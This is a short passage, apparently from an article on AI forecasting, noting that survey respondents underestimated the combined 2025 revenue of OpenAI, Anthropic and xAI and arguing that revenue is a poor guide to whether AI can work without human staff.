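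Forecasters did underestimate how much people would pay for AI. Respondents to the same survey predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but they reached about $30 billion. Revenue can be high even when AI replaces few workers if companies mostly buy it to help their staff, so revenue is a poor guide to whether AI has become reliable enough to work without them.
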